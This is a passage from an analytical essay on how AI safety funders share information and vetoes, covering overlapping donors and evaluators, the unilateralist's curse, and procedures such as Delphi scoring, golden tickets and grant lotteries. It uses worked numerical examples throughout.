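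The Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also advise on large AI safety donations, and Macroscopic may advise people who want to give more than $1m in its areas. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), who run the charities GiveDirectly and Founders Pledge, say they advise some of the most philanthropic people in tech. Their main expertise is in causes other than AI safety, so they may be less likely to repeat the field's opinions, but also less able to judge its research.

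### What grantmakers tell each other

Professional grantmakers also rely on each other. According to 80,000 Hours, they rarely decide on AI safety grants by calculation and mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, the results of similar grants and conversations with peers. In an interview for *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, was asked about relations with the people around Anthropic and OpenAI and said "we try to be collegial and share notes". Coefficient also compares notes with the OpenAI Foundation on preventing and treating disease, he said, but nobody publishes such notes.

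The guide gives an example, blended from real cases, of the kind of information that matters. An applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their staff. They have since had anger management training and seem to get on with their new team. A grantmaker who knows this has to decide whether to mark the proposal down.

If that grantmaker tells four colleagues at other funders only about the screaming, all five may turn the applicant down, and the applicant will never learn why or have a chance to mention the training. Saying nothing could be worse, because another funder might then pay for a team that is about to collapse. A private call can prevent that harm within minutes, but only if the caller includes the details in the applicant's favour.

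Introductions spread favourable judgments in a similar way. BlueDot Impact offers to introduce its seed grant recipients to Coefficient and Longview. This saves good founders months of searching, but founders BlueDot rejected have to approach the same funders without an introduction.

### Who appears in more than one place

Manifund's bulletin and the funders' own lists show many of the connections.

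| Who | Roles |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Funds SFF's rounds, Lightcone Commons and the AI Safety Fund |
| Dustin Moskovitz | With Tuna, the main source of Coefficient's money; also funds SFF's 2026 round and Lightcone Commons |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares, Zach Stein-Perlman, Scott Alexander | Evaluators for Lightcone Commons who have also served SFF |
| Lowe Lundin, Caleb Parikh | Head of the Transformative AI Fund and adviser to it; both are evaluators for Lightcone Commons |
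| JueYan Zhang | Runs AISTOF; sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme |
| Percy Liang | Sits on the same board; Coefficient has funded his research at Stanford |
| FAR.AI | Takes money from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF; sits on SFF's advisory panel |
| Julian Hazell | Former grantmaker at Coefficient; now head of AI strategy at Astralis |
| Michael Belinsky | Led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme; joined the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026 |

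Sharing a donor exposes Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons to the same financial risk, but they don't necessarily make the same choices, since different people assess the projects. Moskovitz may well fund SFF and Lightcone Commons because he wants other people to decide how some of his money is spent.

Funders that share evaluators are more likely to repeat each other's mistakes. At least four of Lightcone Commons' fifteen evaluators have also served SFF. If one of them overrates a laboratory and recommends it to both funders, one person's mistake can look like agreement between two funders. However, an evaluator who has seen how the first grant went may also correct the mistake the second time.

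Through Zhang's seat, knowledge can pass between AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences. But the list of board members doesn't show whether they see individual applications or only discuss research priorities, or whether anyone takes Zhang's advice. It is also uncertain whether staff who change jobs bring their earlier preferences with them. While at Coefficient, Hazell noticed that fellowships had a strong record, and he encouraged a policy institute to start one, with a grant to pay for it. He may also favor fellowships at Astralis, or he may find that Astralis needs something different.

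A list of roles can therefore show that information could have passed between two funders, but not that it did or that it changed a decision. Having no one in common proves little either, because two grantmakers with no formal connection may be close friends or read the same blog. Testing whether the funders judge independently would require comparing their errors, which a later section covers.

Overlap among funders makes a list of backers harder to interpret. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* calls the support "a strong vote of confidence" and names five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Coefficient has funded CSET, while Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both back the AI Safety Fund. The five supporters are therefore not five separate sources of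 money, though their reviewers may have judged FAR.AI separately and been right.

### Do similar backgrounds tilt the grants?

Even grantmakers who never talk to each other may make the same mistakes if they have similar backgrounds. In the discussion of his post, Muehlhauser named four colleagues who had joined his team at Coefficient straight from university or around graduate school and had soon directed a lot of funding. A commenter, Jenna Parr, pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

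Four people are a small sample, and Parr was writing about who gets hired, not which projects win grants. But hiring criteria do favour people from the same circle. Coefficient wanted its senior adviser to have a "pre-existing GCR network" and to know the key organisations, funders and ideas. The 80,000 Hours guide advises would-be grantmakers to build a strong network in the field. These are sensible criteria for the work, but they make a new recruit less likely to bring unfamiliar opinions.

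A shared background probably matters most in judgments about people. The guide's author has often heard grantmakers say that somebody wouldn't "come across well on Capitol Hill". Grantmakers who learned from the same mentors what a persuasive person sounds like may all reject the same unusual candidate. Former researchers may also find it easier to see the merit in a research proposal than in a plan for a public campaign.

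Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said publicly that Coefficient doesn't fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The lack of a grant isn't evidence of that motive, because Coefficient might also think that the campaign won't work or could backfire. Its staff's background might have shaped that opinion, whether or not it is right.

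Berger responds to the broader charge by saying that many of Coefficient's staff come from outside effective altruism, but his example was a vaccine developer, which is little evidence about the AI teams. More relevantly, Muehlhauser wrote that much of Coefficient's success in starting large new AI organisations had come from finding founders outside its immediate networks. The grantees may therefore be more varied than the people who choose them, although those people still decide which outsiders look promising.

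### New donors from AI companies

Anthropic's employees and founders could add many new funders or make the existing ones even more influential. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that they and the OpenAI Foundation had about $370bn in philanthropic assets, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If they spent a tenth of that ($37bn) each year and 5% of the spending went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85bn a year, as much as Manifund expects its thirteen listed funders to give in total in 2026.

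Transformer, a publication about AI, warned that these donors may all think alike. Many of the nonprofits they might support employ people who share their worldview. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. He has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". Early in 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

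Coefficient has asked new funders to correct its blind spots, but Transformer pointed out that this works only if Anthropic's employees don't leave their decisions to Coefficient. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder, which shows how far Coefficient's money reaches.

If 300 new donors each followed one of three advisers, they would provide at most three independent judgments. If the advisers' errors had a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they compare notes, the three judgments would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Donors without advisers could also end up with few independent judgments if they copied the first friend or colleague who seemed to have done the research.

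There is still little evidence that this will happen. Thirty conference guests are a tiny share of Anthropic's staff, and people who attend the same conference don't necessarily give to the same projects. Berger rejected the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation" and said he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give through it, because they are "just [a] bunch of individuals".

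Some of them also know things that professional grantmakers don't. An engineer who runs safety tests may see that a popular research method fails in practice. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, a harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they are experts in it. Engineers add a new judgment when they act on such knowledge, but they may add only money if they are too busy and delegate to an adviser.

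But donors with different opinions can still share a financial interest. Transformer expects groups that want to halt or sharply restrict AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, to receive little of the money from sales of Anthropic shares. Groups whose tests or research help Anthropic look responsible may receive a lot. If that happens, even donors who have never discussed their grants could leave the same groups underfunded.

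Some grantees limit this influence by refusing the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it has been even stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, does accept money from large AI companies. In March 2026, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI company employees. Groups with stricter rules depend more on donors who made their money elsewhere.

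## Sharing objections and vetoes

The best argument against funders relying entirely on their own judgment is that more independent donors would give harmful projects, as well as good ones, more chances to get a grant.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. The most optimistic person in effect decides for the group, so the group takes harmful actions too often, even if everyone means well and people underestimate an action's value as often as they overestimate it. Similarly, the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016).

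Suppose each of five funders has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, and the project needs only one backer. If the funders judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), and with ten funders it rises to 40%. If they all follow one verdict, the chance is only 5%.

Following the majority is safer than following one verdict, though. If the five funders judge independently and then go along with the majority, the harmful project gets money only about 0.1% of the time. A project that needs money from three of the five already requires majority support without a vote, so the curse mainly concerns projects that one funder can pay for alone.

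How bad the project is also matters. In the model Bostrom and colleagues used, each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and anyone with an estimate above zero goes ahead.

| True value of the project | Chance that one funder backs it | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% |
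| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Mildly harmful projects nearly always find a supporter, while terrible ones rarely do. This is reassuring only if funders can tell which projects are terrible, and they may badly misjudge a project that looks useful but has a small chance of causing a disaster.

Sharing a verdict also hurts good projects. In the earlier example of five funders, the chance that a good project gets nothing rises from 8% to 60%. If there are 19 good projects for every harmful one, then at these error rates sharing a verdict is worthwhile only if a harmful grant does at least about 56 times as much damage as a good grant does good. Few grants could do that much damage, so funders have a much better case for sharing objections to those few than for sharing all their verdicts.

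### What counts as harm

A grant can leave the world worse off than if the funder had simply wasted the money. A biosecurity project might publish something that helps people make weapons. Research might make AI products easier to sell without making a catastrophe any less likely, and a clumsy campaign might turn politicians against better campaigns later.

The danger can also grow with the size of the grant. A funder may deliberately give a project less than it asked for because only a small version seems safe. Another funder who sees only that the project is short of money may then provide the rest.

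Campaigns to slow AI development are the hardest to classify. In an online discussion of AI safety funding, one participant feared that vague, ill-informed campaigns would create opposition and damage later efforts. Another replied that time was so short that funders should lower their bar and worry less about such risks. The model assumes that people share the same goals and disagree only because of random errors. But these two might still disagree after seeing all the same evidence, and giving either a veto would let one side of a political argument win.

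It is unclear how often AI safety grants do harm. Young (2026) asked which grants had done the most damage in 2022, when FTX's foundation let many people give away its money at their own discretion (*What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*). Austin Chen of Manifund replied that the major errors were "errors of omission not commission". This is one person's impression, and Manifund runs a similar programme, but Chen's reply fits the worry that funders miss more good projects than they fund bad ones.

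### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people become less willing to act alone until the group no longer acts too often. They suggest several ways to do this, some of which require people to give up more independence than others.

People can share their evidence and reasoning, but this may take a lot of time, and they may not know who else is considering the same action. Sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share. Well-informed people may still disagree after a long discussion.

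Funders can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Before paying for a project, a funder asks how good it would probably be if every other funder had looked at it and said no, which in practice means setting a higher bar. If the true values of projects also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best bar for four funders is an estimate of about 1 instead of 0. The table shows how that changes the chance that at least one of the four says yes.

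| True value of the project | Bar at 0 | Bar at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 9% |
| +0.5 | 99% | 77% |
| +1 | 99.9% | 94% |

The higher bar stops most harmful grants but few of the best projects, and funders still judge independently. Some moderately good projects do go unfunded. Funders also need a rough idea of how many others could support the project, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that few people can do such calculations reliably.

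The remaining option is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means deferring to somebody else's decision while keeping one's own opinion. The group might appoint one person to decide, follow an existing rule or hold a vote. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines. A funder who defers in this way declines to pay for a project but keeps arguing that it deserves money, so the others can still learn from the disagreement.

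When funders vote on whether to go ahead with something, anyone who would do it whatever the result arguably shouldn't have a say in what the others do. If only people able to act can vote, the result may favour action, because those who thought the idea was bad may never have prepared to carry it out. A vote among funders who specialise in some kind of project has the same flaw, since funders who distrust such projects probably fund other things.

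The main objection is that people who ignored their peers have done the world a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them probably thought that nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle might not have improved history on balance, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good only by offsetting too much deference to authority.

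If selective AI safety funders already reject too many unusual projects, more conformity would make this worse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that whether the unilateralist's curse affects an agent depends on how that agent reasons. A funder who already accounts for the possibility of being the most optimistic evaluator has less need for other funders' vetoes.

People who favour having several large funders argue that a handful who compare notes will largely escape the unilateralist's curse. But a small number isn't enough by itself. If fifteen funders never talk and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, there is a 54% chance that at least one will fund it. Talking helps if the sceptics explain their doubts and the most enthusiastic funder is willing to listen.

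### A third party who knows who said no

Funders could handle objections in at least three ways, which give different people the power to stop a grant.

| Design | Who hears an objection | Who can stop the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Query service (a proposal) | A funder who asks | Nobody, but the funder who asked may decide not to pay |
| Advisory Organizations Panel | Staff and funders see the answers; evaluators usually see a count | Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) can refuse to arrange it |
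| Lightcone Commons | By default, all funders and evaluators on the platform | Nobody, but each funder can refuse to pay |

A participant in the same online discussion suggested the query service instead of a public database of applications. The participant worried that a public database would attract entrepreneurs who are used to taking risks and might fund projects that careful grantmakers had rejected for good reason.

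Under the proposal, funders would tell a trusted third party which applications they had rejected. A funder considering a project could then ask the third party about it, and the third party would connect it with any funders that had rejected the project. They could discuss the reasons without anyone else needing to hear about the rejection.

The service protects only funders who ask, and reckless funders are the least likely to ask. It may still help cautious newcomers, who, unlike established funders, have no friends at other foundations they can ask informally.

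It could also lead other funders to repeat a mistaken rejection, because every funder who asked would speak to the same person, who might tell them all the same mistaken story. The applicant might never hear it and so couldn't correct it.

Funders would reduce this problem by recording objections instead of rejections. Suppose 5% of applicants would do harm, and a selective funder rejects all of them along with 90% of the rest. A rejection then raises the chance that an applicant is harmful only from 5% to 5.5%. If the funder instead records a specific concern about harm for 60% of the harmful applicants and 2% of the others, a recorded concern raises the chance from 5% to 61%.

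Funders would learn far more from a service that stored only these concerns, even though it would hold far less information. But 39% of the applicants it listed would still be harmless, so applicants would need a chance to reply before another funder turned them down.

### Nine organisations and a misunderstood veto

SFC, which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps arrange, and may decline to arrange one if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it set up a panel to advise on disputed cases. It invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and nine agreed to take part.

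SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants, give a positive or negative opinion on each or abstain, and add any comments. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The other five remain anonymous.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) first told evaluators and speculators, who make the fund's fast early grants, that its advisory panel would vote on grants and could approve or veto them. *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this a miscommunication caused by confusion inside SFC, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility. According to the correction, the panel only gives advice, and SFC decides which grants to arrange.

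The distinction matters because a veto produces the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If any one of nine organisations could block a grant, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, the project would be blocked 37% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed". A panel that votes would make far fewer such mistakes, provided its members didn't all make the same ones.

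The correction didn't restore the recommended grants that SFC had declined to facilitate. Manifund's report of confusion, delays and backlash is about the round's process in general, so it is hard to say how much of this the panel caused.

Rules about advocacy seem to have caused some of the confusion. *SFF is very suboptimal* complains that confusing eligibility policies, some meant to keep the fund from supporting a large share of "advocacy" projects, wasted evaluators' time and left people uncertain. Another evaluator said the fund had suggested they hold off writing about their greatest concern until it had a final policy in September. They didn't say what the concern was. Evaluators who can't discuss a disputed rule during the round have little chance of correcting it before it affects the grants.

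SFC wants advice from organisations that work in the same area as the proposed grant. These organisations are the most likely to spot a serious flaw, but they may also compete with the applicant for money, staff and influence. FAR.AI, for example, receives money from the fund. There is no sign that any member misused its position, but SFC's description of the panel includes no rule about judging competitors, and outsiders can't check how members voted.

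SFC usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but it shares each organisation's answers only with SFC staff and the funders. This lets members speak freely about people they may have to work with. But an evaluator who sees six negative opinions can't tell whether the six organisations each found a different problem or all heard the same rumour. The count could still sway evaluators, as bare scores swayed the medical reviewers in the Harvard experiments. SFC could pass on the substance of the comments without names, though in a small field evaluators may guess who wrote them.

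A project that SFC refuses to handle might still get money from the round's funders, because both also fund Lightcone Commons. An objection can also come too late. In October the fund withdrew a recommendation after learning of public statements by the recipient that it found objectionable, but the recipient had already received a speculation grant.

SFC expects to consult the panel more if AI makes the world more chaotic, because it thinks more grants will then carry serious risks. It also plans to invite new and different organisations. Members from outside the circle it usually funds would be less likely to share its mistakes.

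### Lightcone Commons: nobody can block a grant

Lightcone Commons lets evaluators recommend any organisation, even one that hasn't applied, and offers no way to block another funder's grant. It may refuse to process a payment through its own nonprofit, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly.

This protects unusual projects from mistaken objections, rivals and majorities, because one funder with enough money can support a project that everybody else thinks worthless. Evaluators can still criticise the project, and other evaluators and funders can answer the criticism before anyone pays. Applicants have less opportunity to respond, because the platform shares evaluations only with funders and evaluators.

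Evaluators can't use a funding order to show how harmful they think a project would be. Suppose one evaluator values a project at +10 and fourteen others value it at -50. The fourteen can leave it off their lists, but they would do the same with a project they thought was merely useless. If a funder has given the first evaluator enough money to direct, the project still gets its grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method of taking turns has a similar weakness, and two of its recommendations in 2025 stood even though evaluators publicly opposed them.

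Opponents could pay for work to undo the damage, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that this can lead to an expensive contest in which each side spends money to cancel out the other's work. Persuading the enthusiast would be cheaper, and opponents are more likely to manage it if they criticize openly than if they stay silent.

Persuasion is harder when grants move quickly. The platform's direct grantors can pay a project before the next round, when few other people may have looked at it. Funders can review each of these grants themselves, have staff go through a checklist, or allow the grants without review. It would be sensible to require a review for work on biological weapons, for example, but not for a $5,000 travel grant.

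### Can funders share a reason without a verdict?

Some reasons for an objection are easy to separate from the verdict. If one funder objects that "the team plans to publish every dangerous answer it gets from the model," another funder can check that with the team, whereas "the team is reckless" leaves much less to check. The second funder might decide that the plan is acceptable, or offer a grant on condition that the team changes it.

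If funders share facts only about projects they reject, even a plain fact can reveal their verdict. A funder could avoid this by sharing the main risks of every project it reviews, including those it funds. Readers would then learn about the risks without learning whether the funder had approved the project.

Funders can't always explain their objections. A former employee may have spoken in confidence, or explaining why a biology project is dangerous might help someone misuse it. The funder can then say only "talk to us before you fund this", which is close to giving a verdict without reasons. Such warnings may be worth the risk of herding when the possible harm is extreme, but they would be a poor way to raise doubts about a team's budget or publications.

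A rejection can also hide grantmakers' support for a project. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* suggests publishing a list of projects that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers think are worth funding but Moskovitz doesn't want to support. The list would spread Coefficient's judgment, but it would also let other funders know that these projects were refused because of the donor's preferences and not because of a flaw.

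Chen would like an "AI safety court" to judge accusations about people's conduct and publish its verdicts and reasons. An applicant could then answer the case against them once instead of losing one grant after another without knowing why. In the same discussion, Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, wanted a way for people to report problems but didn't know how to prevent a chilling effect. Witnesses may stay silent if a court names them, but the accused may still be unable to answer anonymous claims.

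## Ways to share information and keep judgments independent

Funders should warn each other quickly about dangerous projects, but they can usually wait to share opinions about a project's quality until each funder has formed its own. Several procedures either delay the sharing of opinions or protect minority opinions after discussion. Science funders have tried most of them on a much larger scale than AI safety funders have.

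### Score first, talk later

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s.

1. Each expert privately gives an estimate and reasons for it.
2. A coordinator sends everyone the range of estimates and the reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their estimates in private. The coordinator may repeat these steps until the answers settle down.
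4. The average or median of the last estimates becomes the group's answer.

In a Delphi group, experts learn from each other without knowing which opinion came from a famous colleague. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. In many of these studies, students answered questions with known answers, so the results don't show that Delphi would pick better grants.

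Evidence from grant panels suggests that meetings add less than people expect. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores agreed no more closely after discussion than the averages of their members' scores had before it. In another study, discussion made members of the same panel agree more but different panels agree less, so a panel's unanimity partly reflects who was on it. In a large set of panels, discussion moved about one application in ten across the funding line, more often down than up.

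Some funders use distributed peer review, in which applicants score each other's proposals independently, without a panel meeting. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a panel. The two methods chose different winners, although both groups of reviewers weighted the criteria similarly and gave originality the most weight. Nobody yet knows which winners will do better research.

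Scoring applications before seeing colleagues' notes takes time, because evaluators can't use those notes to decide what to read. A funder with hundreds of applications could limit private first scores to the thirty most promising, plus a random sample of the rest.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a process fairly close to Delphi. Its evaluators draw their curves before they meet and revise them afterwards, but unlike Delphi participants, they know whose arguments they are hearing. grantmaking.ai let its reviewers see each other's scores, and Lightcone Commons shows rankings by default. Lightcone Commons could still get independent first opinions by hiding the rankings from each evaluator until they submit a first version.

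### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used golden tickets since 2017 in a programme for unusual research ideas. According to Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three panel members independently rate each anonymous application, and each reviewer can use one golden ticket. The foundation tries to fund every application that gets one.

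It is unclear how often those votes matter. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) covers 2,041 applications to the same programme from 2017 to 2021 and states that funding depended only on combined scores.

The Gates Foundation has used a similar rule for small grants in global health. Each reviewer read about 100 anonymous proposals per round and could give one a "Gold" rating and up to five a "Silver". Reviewers didn't confer and had no way to mark a proposal down. According to Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, a Gold greatly improved a proposal's chances. In their sample of 6,794 proposals, 635 won $100,000 each. Grand Challenges, the wider family of programmes, says the aim was to avoid the caution of consensus review. It also has a milder rule, under which it may invite an applicant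 to submit a full proposal if a single reviewer is passionate about the idea. That takes the funder some reading time but commits no money.

Malenko, Nanda and colleagues found in *Catching outliers* that investment committees at major venture capital firms similarly let one partner approve an early-stage investment but require a majority for later ones. The firms want to back the rare company that succeeds spectacularly despite obvious flaws. But a venture firm can lose only the money it invests, whereas a harmful grant can do far more damage than its cost.

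Wang ran the most direct test of the idea behind golden tickets, using 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. Wang compared several ways the conference could have chosen extra papers to accept, equal to 10% of the number it did accept. Wang judged each method by how often other researchers later cited the papers it would have added.

| How to choose the extra papers | Citation rank compared with a lottery |
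|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 percentile points higher |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 points higher, but could be chance |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | 1.1 points lower, but could be chance |

The highest single score did well because papers with one high score tend to have high averages too. After adjusting for the average, Wang found no clear benefit from having one enthusiastic reviewer. In 698 pairs of papers with the same average, papers that at least one reviewer had scored above the acceptance bar ranked only 0.17 points higher than their matches, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

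These results weaken the case for golden tickets but aren't conclusive. Nobody in the study used a real ticket, and a reviewer with only one may choose more carefully than a formula based on high scores. Wang found citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers. The study also measured average citations, while supporters of golden tickets hope for a few exceptional successes.

Feliciani (2026) points out in *Wildcard in the review panel* that reviewers who use the ticket before hearing other opinions may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. Reviewers who wait can avoid that, but may be afraid to use the ticket once they hear that everyone else dislikes the proposal. Feliciani suggests asking for a written justification, and warns that so few projects win this way that measuring the effect could take many years.

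In AI safety, SFF's turn-taking and its early speculation grants both let one enthusiastic person get a project funded. They are less scarce than a golden ticket, because one evaluator or speculator can back many projects.

### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Reviewers find it hard to rank proposals close to the funding line. Wang cites an analysis of Australian scores that found 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. When extra public money let a US health institute fund 165 grants below its usual line, those grants received about as many citations per dollar as 458 grants above it.

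Some funders have reviewers remove weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council among these funders.

The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science, began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. About 60% of applicants pass its quality check and enter the draw. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications rose just as much, from 13% to 19%, so most of the gain may have come from the change in who applied.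 The Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see what the research achieved.

Lotteries can also undo some of the harm from shared opinions. Suppose a good project applies to five funders that all give it the same middling score. If each funds only the projects it ranks higher, this one gets nothing. If each instead draws lots among the projects that pass its quality check and funds 40% of them, the chance that all five reject this one is about 8% (0.6⁵), the same as with five independent judges in the earlier example. The funders must hold separate draws, though, and a lottery can't help a project that they all wrongly exclude beforehand.

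A simple lottery can fund a proposal that is clearly worse than one it rejects. It also creates a new cutoff at the edge of the draw, where a small change in score can sharply change a proposal's chance of selection. In tests on data from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) found that changing one review by one point could change that chance by more than 30 percentage points. The paper proposes making the chance rise gradually with the score.

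Manifund's bulletin does not describe any AI safety funder that awards grants by lottery. A lottery would suit small, low-risk grants best. It would be reckless for projects that might do serious harm, because a misjudged project would have the same chance of being funded as a good one.

### Budgets that one person controls

Funders can also protect independent judgment by giving several people money that each can grant without anyone else's agreement. Manifund's regrantors work this way, as do SFF's speculators and the direct grantors at Lightcone Commons. They can also decide quickly. For example, the Falcon Fund, which the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch leads on Manifund, offers grants of mostly $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within a week.

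The best evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy technology. Its programme directors can read expert reviews but choose projects at their own discretion. Goldstein and Kearney found that the directors tended to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about more, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. In the short term, the funded projects performed about as well as those that traditional peer review would have chosen.

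This can be consistent with Wang's results, because Wang's formulas used only the scores, while a director can also read why the experts disagree. Discretion may be valuable because people learn things that the scores don't capture. ARPA-E also employs its directors to know a field well, and few part-time regrantors can match that knowledge.

Giving someone a separate budget adds little independence if they already judge the same projects elsewhere. Abramovitch, for example, was one of grantmaking.ai's three reviewers. On Manifund, where proposals and grants are public, later regrantors can copy earlier ones. Having many separate budgets also brings back the unilateralist's curse.

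### People who would make different mistakes

Private scoring and separate budgets can't remove mistakes that people already share. The Gates Foundation's reviewers came from many scientific fields, and some may have come from business or government. They judged anonymous proposals without conferring. Yet Kolev and colleagues found that they tended to favour proposals with broad words over those with narrow, technical ones, even though broad words predicted weaker scientific results. This preference helps explain why women, who used more narrow words, got lower scores.

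Evaluators with different job titles can still make the same errors. Before appointing anyone, a funder could ask candidates to assess the same ten old proposals, then look for people who disagree with the existing panel for good reasons.

Outsiders usually know less about AI safety, but they can still improve a panel's average. Suppose five insiders each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average score is 0.6. Now replace two of them with outsiders whose errors are independent but have a variance of 1.5:

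variance of the new average = (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5) / 5² = 0.36

The panel's average becomes more accurate even though two of its members are less accurate. In this example, the swap would do harm only if the outsiders' error variance exceeded 4.5. An outsider's mistake does much more damage with a golden ticket, because it isn't averaged with anyone else's judgment.

SFF has done some of this through its Fairness Track. At Lightcone Commons, some evaluators think alike on important questions. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote a book together about the danger of AI.

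### One proposal, three procedures

Suppose five funders privately score an unusual proposal 9, 4, 3, 3 and 2 out of 10. They fund projects that score at least 7. The funder who gave it a 9 is right, because she understands a technique that the others have never used.

If the funders average their scores, the proposal gets 4.2 and fails.

If they hold an open discussion instead, the funder who gave it a 2 might speak first and list several plausible weaknesses. If everyone else then moves halfway towards 2, the scores become 5.5, 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2. The proposal now fails even if each funder controls a separate budget, because its only supporter has dropped below the bar.

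Under the third procedure, the funders record their scores privately before the discussion, and anyone who gives the proposal at least 7 may fund it alone. The funder who gave it a 9 hears the objections but can still fund it based on her first score. She does, although her score after the discussion would have been too low to qualify.

Now suppose a biology proposal gets the same scores, but the enthusiast is wrong. The project would publish something that helps people make a weapon, and the other four have noticed.

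| Procedure | Score that decides | Good unusual proposal | Harmful proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of private scores | 4.2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Open discussion led by a sceptic | 5.5, the highest left | Rejected | Rejected |
| Private scores and one champion | 9 | Funded | Funded |

No rule based only on these scores would let the funders fund the first proposal and stop the second. They would need to ask a separate question about harm, and require a second supporter or an expert check if anyone describes a specific danger.

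Suppose that of 20 proposals with this pattern of scores, four would each do 10 units of good, 15 would each waste 1 unit, and one would do harm. Without a check, the champion rule is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 25 units (40 − 15). If a check stops the harmful project 80% of the time and wrongly stops 10% of the others, the rule is worthwhile up to about 112 units of harm (0.9 × 25 / 0.2). Even with the check, the rule would be a poor bet for work that could cause a catastrophe.

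Good projects may also compete for the same money. If another proposal narrowly missed the bar with five scores of 6, Wang's results suggest that it would usually be the better choice for one extra grant. To justify funding her project instead, the champion needs to know something that her score of 9 doesn't convey.

### Why grant lists can't show herding

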